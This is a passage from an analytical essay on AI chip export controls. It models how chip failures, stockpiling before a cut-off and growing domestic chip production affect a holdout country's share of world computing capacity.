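If half the chips failed overnight, the holdout's share would drop as much as it does in nine months when the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. If efficiency tripled each year, the remaining chips would match the original stock's capability after about eight months. Even after losing 90% of its chips, the holdout would regain its original capability in a little over two years. Only losing nearly all the chips would end the problem, and no known fault in today's A100s and H100s seems likely to cause that.

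### Stockpiling before a cut-off

A government that expects to be refused chips can buy more while they are still on sale. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a critique of American export controls, lists this among China's ways of coping with them.

Sales estimates don't clearly show that Chinese companies rushed to buy chips before past bans. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's shipments of the H800 to China rose from 7,000 in the first quarter of 2023 to 57,000 in the third, just before Washington banned the chip. But between the second and third quarters, H800 shipments rose 76% while shipments of the H100 and H200 elsewhere rose 72%. Shipments of the H20 rose 11% in the quarter before its ban in April 2025, while the computing capacity of all Nvidia's AI chips grew by more than a third. Epoch AI bases these estimates partly on rough revenue shares covering several quarters, so they could hide some stockpiling.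 Nvidia's limited supply may also have stopped Chinese companies from buying as much as they wanted.

How much a stockpile helps depends on what the holdout wants it for. If a holdout multiplies its stock by *m* before the cut-off, it delays any given fall in its share by

ln *m* ÷ (*g* + *d*) years.

At 2.5-fold annual world growth and a 3% annual loss rate, doubling the stock gives a country about nine more months. The hypothetical holdout would have to buy another million H100-equivalents, or 400,000 B200s. At Epoch AI's estimated price of $37,000 each, the chips alone would cost about $15 billion, a poor return for a country trying to keep up with the leading AI companies.

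A country that wants computing for its own purposes would do much better, because twice the stock can do twice as much work for as long as the chips last. At a 3% annual loss rate, the number of working chips would take 23 years to fall to its level before the doubling. Stockpiling spares is cheaper than doubling the stock. The holdout could replace ten years of failures with about 300,000 spare H100-equivalents, if the spares fitted its servers and it stored them properly.

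A coalition should therefore avoid giving long notice of a refusal, or should limit orders during the notice period. This matters most if the coalition fears particular uses of computing, because extra chips help a holdout pursue those uses for years.

### Inflow that grows

The stock settles at *I* ÷ *d* only if inflow is constant, but a holdout with its own chip industry will try to increase its inflow. If inflow grows at a continuous rate *h*, the stock eventually grows at *h* too, and the holdout's share of world capacity changes at a rate of *h* − *g*. The holdout therefore keeps its share in the long run only if its inflow grows as fast as world capacity.

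Current projections for Huawei imply growth of about 25% a year until 2028. If the hypothetical holdout's inflow began at 200,000 and grew at that rate, its stock would reach 2.6 million in five years, assuming a 3% loss rate. If world capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, the holdout's share would still fall to a tenth of its original level in 3.1 years, compared with 2.4 years without any inflow. But if world growth slowed to 1.3-fold a year, the holdout would keep more than half its original share after ten years. Refusing to sell it chips would then do little to reduce its importance by any measure.

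Inflow probably can't jump suddenly. *GATE* cites an estimate that a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, and assumes costs rise steeply when an industry expands quickly. A coalition would therefore have some warning and could respond by restricting chipmaking equipment.

If Anyone Builds It, a website with a draft treaty on AI, recommends stricter limits on chipmaking equipment than on chips, since a factory can produce chips for many years. Selling chips to a country that might later leave the coalition also has lasting effects. At a loss rate of 3% a year, a single shipment of 200,000 chips leaves 148,000 working after ten years. But a factory that makes 200,000 chips a year would add 1.7 million working chips over the same period, nearly 12 times as many.
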